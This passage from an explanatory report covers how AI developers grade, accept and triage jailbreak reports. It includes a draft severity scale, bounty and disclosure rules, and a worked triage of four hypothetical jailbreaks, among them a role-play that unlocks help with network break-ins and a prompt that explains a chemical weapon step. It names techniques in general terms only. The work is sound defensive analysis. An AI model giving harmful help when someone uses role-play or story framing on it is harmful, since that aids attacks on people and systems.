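A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests in the safety margin, or occasionally more ambiguous ones, but doesn't reach the core harmful behaviours. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor. The vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found clearly belong in that category. The exploit code is harder to classify as minor, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5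 should block. Calling the whole jailbreak minor therefore depends on the finding that weaker models could write the same code.

The three categories combine two questions, how harmful the help is and how much of it there is, so a jailbreak that works on every request in the safety margin but on nothing worse doesn't clearly fit any of them. Anthropic also says that narrow harmful jailbreaks are typically of low to moderate severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. That makes sense for a cyberattack that needs dozens of different steps, but it's a poor guide when one answer is enough to do the damage, for example when the model supplies the one step someone was missing to make a poison.

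### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale treats the two questions separately. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the draft rates a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating comes from scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for output that matches an expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if only some of the output works and the attacker needs expertise to pick it out.
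- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, can score zero.

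If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets an initial level. Staff may raise this level if they think it understates the risk, but they may not lower it. The draft suggests raising it when a single output is dangerous enough on its own to need a response, when no fix will be available soon, or when the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other open findings.

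Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbroken model that found it would have provided a large gain. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, and the rating falls to CJS-0 even though the model does the same thing.

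The example also shows how the rule about zero gain could go wrong. A responsible tester who has found a way past the safeguards might well demonstrate it on Log4Shell because that flaw is old and the demonstration is safe. Judged by its output, the jailbreak would be rated informational. But if the same technique would work on undiscovered flaws, it belongs near the top of the scale. Staff should therefore find the hardest task on which the technique works before they score the gain. Amazon's report raises the same problem. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the gain is zero and scoring ends before anyone asks about breadth.

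A jailbreak's severity rating also depends on which tools count as already available to attackers. FAR.AI found that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If the help those models give when jailbroken counts as available, one company's weak safeguards lower the rating of jailbreaks on other companies' models. If it doesn't count, a developer may spend weeks blocking help that attackers can buy cheaply elsewhere. A developer could reasonably report both ratings.

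Adding the scores, however, can underrate a dangerous jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak gives an expert serious help with attacking a power grid, but it works on only one target, takes great skill to use and is known only to a trusted reporter. It could get the top score for gain and zero for everything else, so its total would be no higher than that one score. The right to raise the rating is essential in cases like this. Discoverability is the least stable of the four scores, since a secret technique can become public overnight. Staff need to rescore a jailbreak when that happens, and they shouldn't delay a fix because the reporter has kept quiet so far.

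The tests from earlier sections can supply some of the scores. Testing different kinds of new requests gives an estimate of the failure's breadth. The failure rate on repeated tries indicates how much work an attacker has to do, because a technique that succeeds 2% of the time takes 50 tries on average. If three people who don't know each other report the same technique in one week, it is easy to discover, even if the first of them said it was hard to find.

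Security teams have used a similar rating for ordinary software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it in the next 30 days, and SSVC uses a series of questions to reach a decision, such as whether to act now or wait for the next scheduled update. Anthropic's scale combines severity with likelihood of exploitation but mostly leaves open how to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but a company that rates a jailbreak CJS-2 still has to decide what to do about it.

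In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system, also modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the axes in the July draft.

### What counts as a reportable failure

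Companies can only rate failures that people are able to report, and they set very different conditions for reporting. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, in which they ask for one jailbreak that gets the model to answer a whole set of questions. This selects for universal jailbreaks and filters out prompts that worked by luck.

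The choice of threshold matters a lot. Suppose a jailbreak has an 80% chance of working on each dangerous question, independently of the others, and each question gets one try. It will get answers to all eight questions in a set only about 17% of the time, but to more than five of them about 80% of the time. Anthropic's researchers used the second threshold to define a high-risk jailbreak when they compared versions of their classifiers. A bounty that required all eight answers would usually reject this jailbreak, even though it would be very useful to an attacker.

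*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from another bounty programme, 0DIN, bases 40% of a jailbreak's score on how many companies and models it affects, 30% on its flexibility across subjects and 30% on how dangerous its answers are. Rewarding jailbreaks that work on many models makes sense for a programme that covers many companies. A single developer should give this far less weight, since a broad weakness in its own model may not affect others.

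At the DEF CON 32 hacker conference in 2024, participants looking for flaws in the open model OLMo had to give statistical evidence that a problem was systematic, so one striking answer wasn't enough. The alarm report would do well under this rule, with 41 failures in 100 new prompts against four in 100 controls, though it would earn nothing from a bounty for chemical weapons failures. The prescription report wouldn't qualify under either. But gathering statistics takes hours, and a member of the public who stumbles on a dangerous answer shouldn't have to do a study before anyone reads the report, since the developer can run the tests.

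Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty and prefers that people report them with the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its reason, that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This has some merit, because if a hundred reports are examples of one broad weakness that takes months to remove, paying for each of them achieves little. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, and Peng and colleagues found the same with one example of each jailbreak method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's buttons, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but not describe how the jailbreak works. A developer needs that description to tell a broad weakness from an accident.

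Other companies are harder still to reach. Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks too. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with screenshots of the model explaining how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, because a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence. That is plausible, but the company may also have received more messages than its staff could answer.

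Bounty programs usually require reporters to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's bars participants from revealing jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)" without its consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Secrecy is reasonable while a jailbreak still works, but permanent secrecy also hides how often jailbreaks occur and how quickly companies fix them. It is especially awkward when a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, because the agreements don't clearly allow the finder to warn those companies. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once the timing is settled with Anthropic.

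In the short term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept reports year-round on all serious subjects and to publish the rubric it uses to grade them, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period ends. Later, an independent clearing house would grade each jailbreak, inform every affected company at once and publish how long the fixes took. It would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has brokered fixes for ordinary software flaws since 1988. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and therefore has unusual experience of how companies respond, but also a professional stake in outside testing.

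In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre explored in *From bugs to bypasses* how far software vulnerability disclosure can be adapted to AI safeguards. Receiving reports and agreeing on a publication date should carry over fairly easily. Closing a report is harder, because a blocked jailbreak may work again the next day if reworded. A company that publishes a fix date for a jailbreak would therefore need to say which variants it tested.

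### Why an isolated failure can be urgent

It's tempting to put broad weaknesses at the top of the list and isolated failures at the bottom. The harm that failures do in a week depends on more than their breadth:

$$H = \sum_x n(x)\,p(x)\,h(x)$$

Here $n(x)$ is how many times people send prompt $x$ that week, $p(x)$ is the chance that it fails, and $h(x)$ is the harm done by one bad answer. A broad weakness adds many prompts to the sum, but an isolated failure can have a very large $n(x)$ because people can copy the prompt. Suppose one prompt fails 60% of the time and no variation of it fails. If someone posts it on a forum and 5,000 readers try it, they will get about 3,000 harmful answers. If customers send 2,000 burglary requests set in stories that week and 41% succeed, the broad weakness will produce 820 harmful answers.

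When a failure is broad and severe, the developer has to act before it understands the cause. The first step is usually a blunt measure, such as a stricter classifier or a temporary limit on who can use the affected capability, because blocking the reported prompt won't be enough. Staff can relax the restriction when a better fix is ready.

An isolated failure with severe consequences also needs action within hours, and a simple block is nearly ideal for this. Even if the staff are wrong to think the failure is isolated, the block stops people from reusing the reported prompt while testing continues. The staff should keep a copy of the unblocked system, because otherwise the block will prevent them from investigating the failure.

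A broad but mild weakness can wait for the next round of training, since a rushed filter might annoy more customers than the weakness does. It still deserves a proper fix, because small harms to many people add up. The easiest reasonable response to an isolated, mild failure is to record it and move on. The record is useful because several such failures may turn out to have something in common.

Severity mostly determines how soon to act, and breadth determines what kind of fix will work. Severity should also determine how much testing to do before calling a failure isolated. If forty rewordings of a prompt all pass, about 7% of rewordings could still fail. That might be acceptable for requests for rude limericks, but it would be reckless to stop testing there for requests about nerve agents.

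### Triage of four reports

Suppose four reports reach the developer on the same morning. One contains a prompt that got the product to explain a difficult step in making a chemical weapon. Another contains a role-play that got it to help with breaking into company networks. The other two are the alarm report and the prescription report. A screenshot of the prescription answer has spread so widely on social media that journalists are calling. The staff run quick tests on all four.

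| Test | Chemical weapon | Network break-in | Burglar alarm | Forged prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported prompt fails again | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 300 |
| New rewordings fail, one try each | 0 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Related requests fail with the same trick | 0 of 60 | 61 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Related requests fail without the trick | 0 of 60 | 2 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
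| Same help available elsewhere | No | Only for routine steps | Yes | Yes |
| Who has the prompt | The reporter | The reporter | A small forum | The public |

The chemical weapon prompt looks isolated but is certainly severe. The role-play is broad and severe, since it works on 61% of requests for help with break-ins and an expert confirms that some of the answers would speed up a skilled attacker. The alarm weakness is broad, but a locksmith's handbook contains most of what the model reveals. The prescription prompt has not produced another bad answer in 300 tries, and the one it did produce contained only what a web search would find.

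The role-play probably has the largest expected harm, so it seems natural to start there. But if the same few people have to deal with both severe reports, the time each job takes matters too. Say the staff guess that the role-play does 10 units of harm for every hour it stays open and will take 20 hours to contain. They guess that the chemical weapon prompt does 2 units an hour and will take half an hour to block. If they start with the role-play, the total harm before both are contained is

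$$10 \times 20 + 2 \times 20.5 = 241$$

and if they start with the chemical weapon prompt it is

$$2 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 20.5 = 206$$

In general, total harm is lowest when the staff start with the job that has the highest ratio of harm per hour to hours of work. This ratio is 4 for the chemical weapon prompt and 0.5 for the role-play. The units are invented and the guesses are rough, but the order would change only if the staff were wrong by a factor of eight.

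| Order | Report | Immediate step | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical weapon | Block the prompt and close copies; check the logs for other users who got the answer | Test 1,000 rewordings and other weapons; find out why the classifier missed the answer, and correct that |
| 2 | Network break-in | Make the hacking classifier stricter; restrict the strongest abilities to vetted users | Retrain the classifier and the model on many variations of the role-play, then relax the restrictions |
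| 3 | Burglar alarm | Block the version on the forum | Add refusals of burglary requests in stories to the next training run, along with harmless crime stories |
| 4 | Forged prescription | Thank the reporter and answer the journalists | None for now; keep the prompt and run it on new versions |

The role-play restrictions will annoy security professionals doing legitimate work, so the staff should set a date to review the restrictions. The staff should also try the prompt on other companies' models, with those companies' permission, and warn any company whose model fails. The reporter's own agreement may not allow the reporter to do that.

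New results can change the order. If 30 of the 1,000 rewordings of the chemical weapon prompt fail, the failure wasn't isolated, and blocking strings will no longer be enough. The staff would then restrict the whole subject, as they did with break-ins, and move people off the alarm report to work on it. If a second customer reports that a stage-play prompt got the model to explain how to forge a doctor's certificate, someone should reopen the prescription report and test the two together.
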